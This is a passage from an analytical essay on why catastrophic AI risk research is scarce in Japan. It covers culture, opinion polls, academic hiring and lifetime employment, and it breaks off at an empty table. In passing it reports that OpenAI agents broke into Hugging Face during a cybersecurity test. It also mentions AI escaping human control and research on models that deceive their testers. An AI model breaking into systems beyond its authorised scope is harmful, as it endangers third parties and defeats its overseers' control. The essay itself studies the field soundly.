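Some of these reasons aren't specific to Japan. Extinction is hard to imagine in any country, and many American researchers used to doubt that human-level AI was near. Japanese adults have also heard about as much about AI as adults in Germany, France and the United States. About half had heard a lot about it in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Japanese research planners also know about the idea of losing control of AI. In a 2026 overview of the field, the Japan Science and Technology Agency lists superintelligence and AI systems that form inappropriate sub-goals among the risks of AI. Doubt about feasibility may have mattered a great deal in 2023, but AI's progress since then should have weakened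 it.

Yamakawa gives no evidence about deference to senior scientists. Such deference would hold a subject back while they ignored it, but help it once some of them took it up. Yamakawa is a former chief editor at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, so a student who waits for a senior figure to go first now has one to follow.

Some replies to Kadoi expressed low expectations for Japan. One commenter asked how much alignment in Japan mattered when progress towards powerful AI seemed to be coming from the United States. Another pointed out that bridging each cultural gap takes a lot of effort and that resources are limited. These beliefs about Japan, held by people elsewhere, could affect how much foreign money and attention the country gets.

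Yamakawa's list doesn't mention careers, hiring or salaries. One reason is that he was explaining a lack of discussion, and people can discuss a subject without being paid for it. He joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992 and later founded and directed an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, so he may also see career obstacles less clearly than a postdoctoral researcher would. The list better explains why a professor never brings up the subject than why someone who already works on it every weekend can't find a job. Beliefs could explain the lack of jobs only if employers and funders held them.

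### Astro Boy and the Shinto ceremony

The cultural explanation also appears in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper separates AI's everyday social risks from the possibility that future AI will threaten humanity's survival, and argues that Japan doesn't share the West's anxiety about the latter. It attributes this difference to religion and popular culture, and uses it to explain why the Japanese government prefers voluntary guidelines.

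Staff at Conjecture thought that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto led some Japanese researchers to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and aligned by default. One reader of their account pointed out that many of Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy stories concern civil rights for robots, and that fear of rogue machines plays little part in them. The reader also recalled a story from Frederik Schodt's 1988 book *Inside the Robot Kingdom* about factories that held a Shinto ceremony to welcome a new robot. Kadoi also hopes for a friendly relationship with AI and connects that hope with animism and polytheism.

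These examples show that the ideas exist in Japan, but not how many AI researchers hold them or whether they affect anyone's choice of research topic. People who hold these ideas may also still take precautions, as when a factory blesses its robots and puts a safety fence around them.

### Neither excited nor nervous

Opinion polls are a better test, and they don't show strong enthusiasm for AI in Japan. The polling company Ipsos surveys attitudes to AI every year, and in 2024 it polled more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Among other things, it asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and whether they agreed that these made them excited.

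The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, describes the Japanese answers in that round as strikingly pessimistic. They resembled those of several Western countries and were much less optimistic than those elsewhere in Asia. Few Japanese respondents expected AI to improve their own lives or society. The foundation suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience with AI. Only about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries with comparable data.

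Pessimism about AI's benefits is hard to reconcile with the friendly-robot account, but it isn't the same as fear. A survey by Ipsos (2026) found that people in Japan were both less excited and less nervous about AI than people in other countries in the region. Australians were mostly nervous (67%, with 36% excited), and South Koreans were mostly excited (74%). If people in Japan saw AI as a friend, they should be calm and excited, but their low scores on both questions look more like indifference. Some of this may come from respondents avoiding strong statements, which would lower both scores.

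Most Thais are Buddhist, yet 77% were excited about AI and 61% were nervous, so Buddhism doesn't generally keep people calm about it. Shinto might still have that effect in Japan, but comparing countries can't test this because Shinto is hardly practised anywhere else.

Tetsushi Tanibe (2026), in a Waseda University bulletin, compared people within Japan and found that those who feel close to AI are more accepting of AI using data. This is roughly the mechanism proposed in the cultural explanation, but it concerns privacy rather than catastrophic risk. People who imagined AI as following rules were more concerned about unforeseen risks.

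### Asking about extinction

Most Japanese polls on AI have no question about catastrophe. The survey in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), a government white paper, covers worries such as leaked data, fake videos, crime and false answers. The item closest to catastrophe is a bad decision by AI that causes deaths or loss of property.

The best direct evidence comes from a British government survey, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. In October 2023, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed adults online in nine countries, including 1,137 in Japan, and weighted the answers to match each country's population. Deltapoll asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The table shows the answers alongside results from two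 other 2023 polls. Ipsos (2023) asked people in 30 countries how worried they were about AI-made fakes that spread disinformation, and the news agency Kyodo asked about regulation in a telephone poll that The Japan Times (2023) reported.

| Question (2023) | Japan | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | between 40% and 56% | 40% in Germany, 56% in South Korea |
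| Independent experts should test powerful AI | 59% | up to 76%, in Britain and Singapore |
| Support for a government-backed AI safety institute | 51% | up to 65%, in Italy |
| Worried about AI-made fakes | 68% | 75% on average |
| Want stricter regulation of AI development | 69.4% | – |

Support for testing and for a safety institute was lower in Japan than in any of the other eight countries, which fits the idea of a less worried public. But Japan wasn't an outlier on the extinction question. Agreement was lowest in Germany and highest in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. When Deltapoll asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, the largest group in Japan, as in the United States and Britain, said they do, while the largest group in South Korea saw more benefits.

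Still, average opinion may be a poor guide to a field made up of unusually worried people. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve of the same width in every country, and that people agree with the extinction statement once their worry passes a certain level. The gap between 40% and 56% agreement then means that average worry differs by about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose also that people would change careers over AI only if their worry were at least three standard deviations above the more worried country's average. About one person in 740 would meet that threshold there, but only one in 3,000 in the less worried country. A 16-point gap in a poll could therefore go with a fourfold difference in potential recruits. That is within the range of Japan's shortfall, since paid research there is two and a half to six times too small for the country's place in machine learning.

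Public opinion could matter more than the polls suggest at first sight, but a comparison of Germany and South Korea gives no sign that a worried public produces more safety research. Germany had the lowest agreement with the statement about extinction and South Korea the highest, yet Germany publishes roughly twice as many safety articles relative to its AI research. Two countries prove little, and these articles cover AI safety in the broad sense.

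The beliefs of AI researchers matter more than those of the public, but nobody seems to have published a survey of researchers in Japan about extinction or loss of control. The closest thing is the questionnaire from the 2023 conference, whose respondents were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. But if two days of talks were enough to alarm most of them, they can't have believed very firmly in natural harmony with AI.

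### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, and found that loss of human control was among the most common fears about AI (GZERO Media, 2026). The United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Japan wasn't among those five.

A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A major Japanese newspaper put the story on its front page the next day, according to *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026), a forum post by a research engineer in Tokyo whose employer works for J-AISI. The engineer takes the coverage as a sign that Japanese society is interested and concerned, and thinks the field's main problem is now its lack of a strategy. But one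 front-page story is weak evidence about a whole country, especially since newspapers put surprising crimes on the front page whether or not they involve AI.

No Japanese poll on loss of control seems to have followed. *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (Jiji Press, August 2026) reports on a survey about communication, in which 24.9% thought that more advanced AI would replace their friends and family and 65.1% did not. The question doesn't separate people who would welcome this from people who would dread it, but most of the public evidently doesn't expect AI to be such a close companion.

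### Abstract and concrete arguments

Harold Godsoe thinks the problem lies in how people present the risk. Godsoe, a New York lawyer at a Japanese firm and a founding member of AI Safety Tokyo, had lived in Tokyo for twelve years when he answered Kadoi's question. In his view, the usual argument starts from premises about AI and concludes that there is a small chance of one very specific disaster, which people must urgently prevent. He says people who think in terms of context find this hard to follow. He would start from the same premises but argue that AI is very likely to disrupt society, so the urgent task is to gather information. If the case for existential risk is sound, he adds, both arguments should lead to similar action.

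Another commenter, Colin, agreed, adding that no one Colin had spoken to over a weekend of discussions had built or run systems on which lives depend, such as aircraft or nuclear plants. Because Japan is known for being risk-averse, Colin expected a more practical argument to do well there.

Yamakawa's third reason resembles Godsoe's argument, and Yamakawa wrote that he had drawn on the earlier discussion, so the two shouldn't count as independent observations. Events since then fit the argument fairly well. CSIS dates Japanese interest in AI risks to the release of ChatGPT, a product people could try for themselves, and the break-in at Hugging Face made the front page. But ChatGPT also raised interest in AI risk in countries that supposedly like abstract arguments, and Godsoe suspected that most of the world thinks the way Japan does.

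The people who did join are also some evidence against this argument. Yamakawa and Hayashi, both of ALIGN, work on some of the most abstract questions in the field. A different presentation might attract engineers and safety inspectors who aren't interested in the current one, but nobody has compared the two on similar audiences.

### How to live with something you can't control

A belief in coexistence can affect research in two ways. Someone who expects AI to be friendly has no reason to study catastrophe, while someone who thinks control will fail, like the researcher from RIKEN, may study how people could survive afterwards. Some Japanese interest went to machine consciousness, and Conjecture found that researchers in Japan take this subject more seriously than those in the West. Yamakawa's work is a clearer example of the second effect.

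Yamakawa, Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto proposed a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which asks how humanity could adapt, survive and keep as many of its present values as possible in a world where a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), Yamakawa begins with instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves, and accepts that such systems could escape human control. He then proposes, as a working hypothesis, that advanced AI might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions, rather than taking friendly AI for granted.

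*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which began in Japan, likewise presents itself as a response to the growing risk of uncontrollable AI. Its signatories include a manga artist and a science fiction writer as well as AI researchers. One LessWrong reader objected that people could live as equals with a superintelligence only if someone had first solved alignment or control, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control while also looking for ways people might still do well if control fails. The objection is strong if a superintelligence is either fully aligned or hostile. Research on coexistence is more useful if it falls somewhere in between and human choices could still affect how it treats people.

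This work is about loss of control and how humanity could survive it, so it belongs to catastrophic AI risk research even though its answers are unusual. A shift of interest toward such work therefore can't explain why so few people in Japan have paid jobs in the field, unless funders prefer the questions that Western researchers ask. But ALIGN, where Yamakawa and Hayashi developed these ideas, is about as short of money for salaries as Shiba AI Lab, which does more conventional technical research. Koskinen reports plenty of interest across all these groups and says they lack funding.

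## University careers and the case of RIKEN

Scientists usually need a university post to study a question that no company or ministry has asked about. Japanese universities employ about 140,000 researchers with doctorates, according to MEXT's data collection *科学の再興に向けて* (2026). If 30 of them, or about one in 4,700, worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk, Japan's share of that research would match its share of the world's AI articles. People who blame rigid hiring think even this small change is hard for universities, because universities train and hire within subjects that already have professors.

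### From a professor's laboratory to a permanent post

Science and engineering students in Japan usually join a professor's laboratory in the last year of their first degree, and most who continue to graduate school stay at the same university. In 2025, 87% of new master's students in engineering had earned their first degree at the same university, according to MEXT's *大学院関連参考資料集* (2026). Among new doctoral students, 84% in science and about two-thirds in engineering were already at the university. The professor chooses the laboratory's research themes, and a student's thesis normally covers part of one.

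Only about 11% of master's graduates go on to a doctorate, and 7% in engineering. The number of new doctoral students fell for most of two decades but has risen for the past three years.

| New doctoral students | 2003 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working adults | 3,952 | 6,001 | 6,450 |
| Everyone else | 14,280 | 8,381 | 9,762 |
| Total | 18,232 | 14,382 | 16,212 |
| From abroad (included above) | 2,643 | 2,904 | 3,151 |

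The number of doctoral students who don't already have a job has fallen more than the total and is still about a third below its 2003 level. These students are probably freer to take up an unfamiliar subject than those whose employers expect the doctorate to be useful. More than a third of all doctoral students are in medicine and other health fields, while about a quarter are in science and engineering combined.

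Under the old chair system, a professor held a chair in a fixed subject, with an associate professor and one or two assistants underneath, and when the professor retired the university looked for a successor in the same subject. The government removed this system from its standards for universities in 2007. Associate professors can now run their own groups, but many laboratories still have one professor at the top and junior staff who work on related problems. A former student of the laboratory is a natural candidate for a junior post. MEXT's figures count students rather than appointments, so they don't measure how often laboratories hire their former students, but they suggest that many applicants have only worked in one place.

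After a doctorate, academic researchers in Japan usually work on fixed-term contracts. RIKEN's September 2025 advertisement, *Seeking a few Postdoctoral Researchers* (2025), offers a one-year contract, renewable up to a normal maximum of five years, with a review around the third year. Many people spend much longer than five years on such contracts. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the education ministry's research arm, tracked people who finished doctorates in the 2012 academic year. Of those working at universities and public institutes, 29.9% had a permanent post after a year and a half and 59.0% after nine and a half years, according to 日本時事新聞's *博士修了の9.5年後、大学・研究機関の「任期なし」59％ 文科省研究所が追跡調査* (2026). The second figure excludes anyone who had given up on academic work by then, which makes it harder to infer a new graduate's chance of ever getting a permanent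 academic post.

National universities pay their permanent staff largely from a government operating grant. That grant tended to shrink after the universities became separate corporations in 2004, as the science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai explains in *予算拡充、税制改正求め要望書* (2026). A department with a shrinking budget has to cut back existing work before it can hire in a new field.

### The ten-year rule

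Since 2013, Japanese workers who have spent more than five years on fixed-term contracts with the same employer have had the right to a permanent contract if they ask for it. Lawmakers later extended the period to ten years for many researchers. For decades the government had wanted more science without many more permanent public employees, so research institutes such as RIKEN hired many scientists on fixed-term contracts, with lower pay and fewer benefits (*Many Japanese Scientists’ Jobs at Risk from Labor Law Loophole*, The Scientist).

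The extension gave researchers more time to finish long projects, but an employer that didn't want another permanent employee could let the contract run out just before the tenth year ended. The first group reached that point at the end of March 2023. The Science Council of Japan (2022) blamed the extension for the problem and noted that members of a government science council had raised worries about fixed-term researchers as early as May 2012.

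RIKEN had put a ten-year limit into its work rules. Japan Press Weekly, a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that the limit put more than 2,100 fixed-term laboratory workers at risk. It also reported that the union's chair, speaking at a strike rally outside RIKEN's head office, said nearly 80% of RIKEN's researchers and clerical workers were on fixed-term contracts and accused RIKEN of planning dismissals to evade the law.

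RIKEN (2022) reported that 380 employees had contracts due to end in March 2023, compared with about 170 in an ordinary year. Of the 380, 203 came under the ten-year exception and the other 177 worked in 42 laboratories that were about to close. RIKEN attributed the endings to the completion of projects and defended fixed-term employment as necessary for keeping up with science. But in the same document it abolished its limit on how long staff could be employed in total. Staff could now apply for a new project when the old one ended, and those who moved without a break would gain the right to ask for a permanent contract. RIKEN had advertised 175 posts by late September 2022 and planned to fill about 200. It also planned up to 50 support jobs for researchers whose terms were ending. The 380 still had to compete for the research posts, and the new jobs would not keep their laboratories open.

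For Japan as a whole, Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Scientists Face Mass Job Loss Crisis* reported an estimate from the journal *Nature* that about 3,100 researchers at national universities and institutes would reach the limit, and a prediction that 4,500 would become unemployed. The education ministry then surveyed 847 organisations, including private universities, and found 12,397 people who had reached the ten-year point. The table shows their situation, using figures that the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) published in translation.

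| Situation after 1 April 2023 | People |
|---|---|
| Gained the right to ask for a permanent contract | 9,466 |
| Had already signed a permanent contract | 511 |
| Left at retirement age | 425 |
| Left and found another job | 458 |
| Left and had no new job for personal reasons | 38 |
| Left and were still looking | 101 |
| Left, situation unknown | 1,398 |

About 80% had a route to permanent work, and at most 1,499 people were out of a job against their will. This was far less severe than some had predicted, though press attention may have changed how some employers acted. 68.7% of the organisations limited either contract renewals or total years of employment, and the ministry expected the next year's group to have a harder time because the first had used up so much of the budget.

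Some employees sued. One university refused a part-time lecturer a permanent contract after five years, arguing that her career as a researcher put her under the ten-year exception. The Tokyo High Court rejected this use of the exception, according to General Union's *Tokyo High Court*. Nagasaki University settled with a Belgian assistant professor whose job it had ended just before the five-year point. The university paid him ¥28.5 million and gave him a permanent post from October 2023. His lawyer said such a result was rare for a plaintiff (*Settlement between Nagasaki University and a foreign assistant professor in a lawsuit*, 2023).

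These outcomes are good for the people concerned, but they may not help a new subject. Nearly 10,000 researchers gained a claim to permanent work in subjects their employers had chosen years earlier, when almost nobody in Japan had heard of AI alignment. If budgets don't grow, their salaries leave less money for anyone who wants to work on something else.

### Large continents and small islands

If Japanese universities have trouble taking up new subjects, the trouble should extend beyond catastrophic AI risk. NISTEP's Science Map groups the world's most cited papers into research areas, which grew in number from 598 in the 2002 edition to 919 in the 2020 edition. NISTEP counts a country as active in an area if it contributed to at least one of the area's core papers, which come from the top 1% by citations. Japan was active in 31% of the 919 areas, while Britain and Germany were each active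 in 50% to 60%.

NISTEP also classes large areas whose topics change little as "continents", and areas with few links to the rest of science and a high turnover of topics as "small islands". Compared with the other major countries, Japan has a high share of continents and a low and falling share of small islands. MEXT thinks this may mean that Japanese researchers concentrate on established subjects and join new ones late. Catastrophic AI risk research in 2020 would have fitted the small island category well.

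This measure can mislead, because a country with few highly cited papers will miss small areas more often than large ones, even if its scientists are as adventurous as anyone else's. Suppose a small area has 5 core papers and a large one has 50, and that countries' papers fall among them at random. A country that contributes to 10% of core papers has a 41% chance of appearing in the small area and a 99% chance of appearing in the large one. For a country that contributes to 3%, the chances are 14% and 78%. The second country seems to favor continents much more, only because it has fewer top papers. This effect might explain part or most of Japan's pattern.

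Japan ranks thirteenth for papers in the most cited 10%, behind countries with far fewer scientists. It has about 3,160 such papers a year. Britain has 7,696, the United States 29,911 and China 84,392, according to *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*. Twenty years ago Japan ranked fourth. Some of the fall comes from the growth of Chinese science, whose authors increasingly cite each other, so NISTEP recalculated the ranking using only citations from the G7 and other OECD countries. By that count Japan still fell from fourth to eighth and then to eleventh, as JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) reports.

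Rigid hiring may not be the main reason for this. NISTEP's analysis of why Japanese universities' output of papers stopped growing pointed to academics having less time for research from the mid-2000s and to flat spending and staff numbers in the 2010s. University teachers now spend about 30% to 40% of their working time on research. Professors with so little research time have a good reason not to learn a new field, whatever the hiring rules are.

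### Who arrives from elsewhere

New research subjects often spread when researchers move between countries. A postdoctoral researcher who has spent two years in a group at Berkeley comes home with methods, contacts and some idea of which questions are worth asking. Fewer researchers go abroad from Japan than from comparable countries. According to MEXT, OECD data show that few researchers enter or leave Japan. Japan sends about a third as many master's and doctoral students abroad as South Korea, which has less than half Japan's population, and about a sixth as many as Germany.

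The number of researchers whom Japanese institutions send abroad for a month or longer has declined since 2000. Visits to Japan of that length have nearly recovered from the pandemic, at about 13,000 in the 2023 financial year, or 97% of the 2018 level. Shorter visits were still at only 55%. Authors in Japan wrote 36.2% of their papers with a foreign co-author in 2021–2023, against 60% to 70% in Britain, Germany and France. (European countries are small and close together, so some of that gap is geography.)

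Low pay is one reason for researchers not to come or return to Japanese universities. These universities spend about ¥5.9 million a year per researcher on staff costs, compared with ¥9.6 million in South Korea and around ¥14.5 million in Germany and France. The figures are adjusted for prices and come from different years between 2019 and 2022. Someone who could get a job at an AI company abroad would give up far more by working at a Japanese university.

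Some institutions are much more international than average. RIKEN has more than 700 non-Japanese research staff, according to Science Business. A foreign researcher who already works on catastrophic risk could fit in at a place like that if it had a reason to hire one.

### How a topic gets stuck

A master's student in engineering might want to study whether language models can deceive the people who test them, but belong to a laboratory that works on medical images. The professor may be sympathetic but can't judge the plan, has no grant for it and knows nobody to ask. The student could move to another university for the doctorate, but few science students do, and the student would first have to find a professor there who works on a related topic. Most likely, the student would write a thesis on medical images and read about deception in their spare time.

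If the student finishes the doctorate and gets a contract like the one RIKEN advertised, the review comes after about three years. That is probably enough time to publish a paper on a familiar problem, but it may be too short for a new line of work. Later, the members of a hiring committee, all from established subjects, can't tell whether the work on deception was important. Hardly anyone on the faculty has come from a foreign group that could vouch for it. So nobody becomes a professor in the subject, and the next student has the same problem.

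Each step in this explanation is plausible, but parts of it also apply to countries where the field grew. Postdoctoral researchers in the United States and Britain have short contracts too. The risk of picking an unproven subject has also shrunk, because safety papers are now common at the main machine-learning conferences. A young researcher can work on interpretability or deceptive models and publish in venues that hiring committees respect. Research on how governments should prepare for a loss of control over AI, or on whether future AI systems would seek power, is harder to fit into an existing department and is probably still a risky choice for a career.

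Catastrophic risk research abroad also grew outside universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was a non-profit from the start and didn't need a faculty's approval. University hiring can explain Japan's shortage of professors and doctoral students in this field, but not why nobody has funded a similar Japanese non-profit.

### What RIKEN's AI centre proves

Machine learning was also a small subject in Japan not long ago, yet RIKEN built a large centre for it. RIKEN set up the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) in 2016 as part of an education ministry programme, with Masashi Sugiyama of the University of Tokyo as director. In 2025 the centre had 46 papers at NeurIPS. RIKEN built it under the same contracts, pay and hiring customs that supposedly keep new subjects out, including during the years when it was preparing to end hundreds of contracts.

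On 36 of the 46 papers in RIKEN AIP's announcement, at least one author gives both the centre and a Japanese university as an affiliation. The centre could give money, colleagues and a second affiliation to people who already had a place at Tokyo, Kyoto, Osaka or Nagoya, including doctoral students, so it didn't have to wait for universities to create posts in machine learning. It also didn't need many senior people to produce many papers. Taiji Suzuki of the University of Tokyo is an author of 7 of the 46 papers, and of 8 of the 29 that RIKEN AIP (2025) lists for ICML the same year.

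This is good evidence that the Japanese system can expand an AI field when a ministry pays and well-known professors lead. A centre for catastrophic risk research could use the same method and pay researchers with posts elsewhere for part of their time. Filling the shortfall this way would be cheap, since 15 or 30 researchers would be a small unit by RIKEN's standards.

But the comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Japan already had machine learning professors in 2016, and the subject was close to statistics and computer science, which had departments. Many of the centre's papers belong to long-standing branches of machine learning, such as bandit problems (how to choose among options while still learning how good each one is) and the theory of why neural networks generalise. Catastrophic risk research has fewer senior people to start from, and part of it has no parent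 discipline. The centre's output has also grown more slowly than the field's. It had 29 papers at ICML in 2025 and 43 in 2026, but the conference nearly doubled in size, so the centre's share fell from 0.9% to 0.7%.

### Finding a supervisor

The same lists show what a doctoral student in Japan can already study. Rei Higuchi and Suzuki had a paper at ICML 2025 on a statistical method for aligning language models with people's preferences. At NeurIPS, Masahiro Fujisawa of the University of Osaka and colleagues presented work on judging the quality of human feedback, and Youhei Akimoto of the University of Tsukuba co-authored a paper on reinforcement learning that provably respects safety limits. Another paper, with an author at the University of Tokyo, described a simple attack that works on some of the best commercial models of the time. Judging by their titles, none of the 75 papers from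 the two conferences is about catastrophe. But a student who wants to work on alignment in the narrow sense, or on attacks and robustness, can find a supervisor with an excellent publication record and learn skills that carry over to research on catastrophic risk.

The choice is much narrower for catastrophic risk. The alignment projects that Takahashi listed in 2024, one of them on superintelligence, seem to have started when established researchers, such as Takahashi and Yamakawa, added the subject to their existing work. The hiring explanation predicts this, because established researchers don't have to convince a committee that the topic is respectable. But we would expect the same in the early years of almost any academic subject, so this is only weak evidence for the explanation.

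A student with a willing supervisor may be able to do this research without anyone creating a post, but can't count on a job afterwards. The unpaid researchers at Shiba AI Lab have found a topic and a place to publish, but would still need an employer.

### Reforms and what they pay for

In the five-year science plan that the cabinet approved in March 2026, the government partly blames Japan's decline on universities and companies that work in isolation and insist on doing everything themselves. It sets a target of ¥60 trillion in government research spending, according to MEXT, and promises more investment in universities. Two programmes, the Universities for International Research Excellence and J-PEAKS, give selected universities extra money to strengthen their research.

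The clearest improvement has been in support for doctoral students. JST's *6th Basic Plan* (2026) reports a NISTEP survey of 1,826 researchers and experts, which found that conditions for entering a doctorate and for careers afterwards had improved at universities in two support schemes, one of them for young AI researchers. The same respondents rated the number of capable doctoral students "significantly insufficient", the lowest possible rating, as they had five years before. They also thought basic university funding and the diversity of basic research had deteriorated, even though the government had spent about ¥43.6 trillion on research over the period. Some complained that the money goes to a few favoured fields. AI is one of those fields, so catastrophic risk research might benefit if someone presents it as AI research.

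Little of this changes who gets hired. Stipends increase the number of doctoral students, but a student who sees only fixed-term jobs ahead may still prefer to work for a company. RIKEN's decision to abolish its employment limit does affect hiring directly, but individual posts remain temporary, with a five-year maximum in its 2025 advertisement. Researchers can now move from one RIKEN project to the next, but only if they are hired again each time.

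In August 2026 the presidents of the national universities took a list of 20 requests to the education minister. Koiwai reports that they asked for a much larger operating grant and enough money to treat and pay doctoral students as researchers, which would make a doctorate in any subject less risky. They also asked for a wider tax credit on personal donations to universities. With that credit, a private donor could fund a post to study catastrophic AI risk at a Japanese university at a lower cost.

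## Company careers and lifetime employment

A university researcher in Japan may spend ten years on temporary contracts, while a graduate who joins a large company gets a permanent job at once. Employees lose a lot by leaving such a job, and they lose more as they get older. If this keeps the field small, there should be experienced engineers who want to work on catastrophic AI risk but stay at their companies.

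### How a large firm keeps its people

Large Japanese firms hire most of their staff straight from university, in one yearly intake. The government asks them not to start selecting before 1 June, but about 70% of students already have an informal offer by then, according to Takasu and Tamura of the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). Recruits join the company rather than a particular job, and the personnel department moves them every few years, so an engineer might go from speech recognition to a product division and on to planning. The engineer gets to know one company very well, but that knowledge is worth less to other companies. Rival firms have also filled most of their mid-level posts with people they hired as graduates, so they have few openings at the engineer's level.

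Pay rises with age and years of service. The Central Labour Relations Commission's 2025 survey of large companies, published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省), gives "model" pay for someone who joined straight from university, never left and was promoted at the normal speed. On this model, a graduate in an office or technical career earns ¥269,300 a month at 22, ¥434,300 at 35 and ¥652,100 at 55. Bonuses add about five months' pay a year. Pay rises less with service in small firms, where employees with 25 to 29 years of service earned 43% more than new joiners in 2025, compared with 73% more in large firms, according to the ministry's general wage survey.

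The retirement allowance, which a company pays as a lump sum, a pension or both, rises even more steeply. According to the ministry, 90.1% of firms with at least 1,000 employees had such benefits in 2023, compared with 74.9% of all firms. In the large-firm survey, the model allowance for a graduate is ¥3.3 million after 10 years, ¥9.5 million after 20 and ¥25.6 million at retirement, so more than 60% of it comes after the twentieth year. These amounts are for people whom the company retires or lets go. Someone who resigns after 15 years gets ¥4.2 million instead of ¥6.0 million.

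### Has the system loosened by 2026?

Employees in Japan had been with their employer for an average of 12.7 years in 2025 (14.2 for men and 10.4 for women), according to the ministry's *「令和７（2025）年賃金構造基本統計調査」の結果を公表します*. In the survey of large companies, the average was 17.3 years, the same as in 2024. Employees of these companies were 40.9 years old on average, so they had typically joined at 23 or 24.

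About 3.3 million people changed jobs in 2025, just under 5% of everyone in work, according to the Statistics Bureau's *統計メールニュース No.1836* (2026). That number has hardly changed since 2023. But 10.23 million wanted to change jobs or take a second one, the most since comparable records began in 2013. Changing employers becomes less common with age. The labour ministry's *令和７（2025）年雇用動向調査結果の概況* (2026) reports that men who moved to a new employer made up 14.1% of male employees aged 25 to 29, but only 7.8% of those aged 35 to 39. Among women, the rate fell from 17.1% to 9.3%.

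Employers have changed more than employees. In late 2013, about 60% of firms were hiring mid-career staff for regular jobs. By the second half of the 2025 financial year, the share had risen to 84.4%, according to the Recruit Works Institute's *中途採用実態調査（2025年度実績、正規社員）* (2026). The table shows the share of firms that hired mid-career staff, the average number they hired, and how many firms found everyone they needed.

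| Firms | Hired mid-career | Experienced hires per firm | Hires new to the work per firm | Found enough people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–299 employees | 78.3% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 47.4% |
| 300–999 employees | 89.1% | 9.9 | 4.0 | 45.8% |
| 1,000–4,999 employees | 93.6% | 34.3 | 13.4 | 46.0% |
| 5,000 or more employees | 95.9% | 138.2 | 71.3 | 54.7% |
| Information and communications, all sizes | 84.0% | 12.7 | 5.5 | 49.4% |

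Nearly all of the largest firms now hire mid-career staff, but in small numbers. About 210 such hires a year is at most about 4% of the workforce at a company with 5,000 or more employees. The largest firms are also shifting back towards graduates, as 15.2% of them planned to raise the graduate share of their hiring and 9.7% planned to raise the mid-career share. According to an earlier Recruit Works survey, the share that expected to hire more mid-career staff exceeded the share that expected to hire fewer by 29.3 percentage points for the 2025 financial year, but by only 11.6 points for 2026.

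Nobody seems to publish such figures for AI engineers. The closest industry in the statistics is information and communications, which includes telephone companies and broadcasters as well as software firms. About half of its firms couldn't find enough mid-career staff. In the summer of 2026, the share of its firms that expected to add regular employees was 14 percentage points higher than the share that expected to cut them, twice the gap for all industries. An experienced programmer should therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a new job.

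Companies also advertise more "job-type" posts for graduates, but Takasu and Tamura found that most of these only tell recruits what their first posting will be. After that, the usual rotation and promotion can continue. Pay by age has flattened very slightly. In 2025 a 55-year-old graduate earned 2.42 times as much as a 22-year-old, down from 2.49 times a year earlier. As of 2026, joining a company in mid-career is easier than it used to be, but most existing employees stay where they are.

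### Thirteen regulars in Tokyo

Unlike most local safety groups, AI Safety Tokyo mostly attracts mid-career professionals and academics rather than students. In a progress report written after the 2025 conference, the organisers said the group had reached 100 people since it began, of whom 52 had come more than once. A typical seminar drew seven people, and the group had 13 regulars.

Such people have more skills to offer than students, the organisers wrote, but care more about job security and their prospects over the next several years. Many of the regulars wanted a career in AI safety and were "merely lacking for good opportunities" to have one in Japan. The organisers asked to hear from professors who would supervise doctoral students, multinational companies with a Tokyo office, and Japanese companies that needed help in following AI rules. (The last kind of job would probably have little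 to do with catastrophe.)

If all thirteen regulars found full-time paid work on catastrophic risk, Japan's total would rise from 2.5 to 15.5 FTE, almost the 16 expected from the country's maximum share of the main machine-learning conferences.

The organisers mention two obstacles, caution and a shortage of posts, and only caution has much to do with lifetime employment. They don't say how many members work for large Japanese companies, and some may well be foreigners at foreign firms.

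The organisers thought they lacked people with time and energy more than they lacked money, although they added that money could buy some of that time. One would expect this of a group whose members have demanding full-time jobs. The TARA course is designed for such people and meets on Saturdays for 14 weeks, so programmers can retrain without taking time off, according to the listing *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*. But TARA runs in the same form in Sydney, Melbourne and Singapore, so people in countries without Japan's employment system also want to keep their jobs while they learn.

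### What a one-year grant costs at 37

Research grants have mostly lasted only 6 to 12 months. Koskinen reports that some independent researchers decided this was too insecure compared with a job at a traditional company or a well-paid start-up. A hypothetical example gives some idea of what they would risk, though its totals depend on its assumptions.

An engineer joins a large company at 22 and resigns at 37 to work for a year on a grant. Model pay at that age, including bonuses but not overtime, is about ¥8.2 million a year (linearly interpolated between the survey's figures for ages 35 and 40). The grant pays ¥6.5 million, Koskinen's estimate of what an average mid-career researcher earns in Japan, so the engineer earns about ¥1.7 million less that year. At 38 the engineer looks for a job, and then works until 60, which is still the retirement age at about 70% of the surveyed companies.

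The table compares four outcomes with never having left.

| What happens after the grant | Pay lost in the grant year | Pay lost later | Retirement allowance lost | Total loss |
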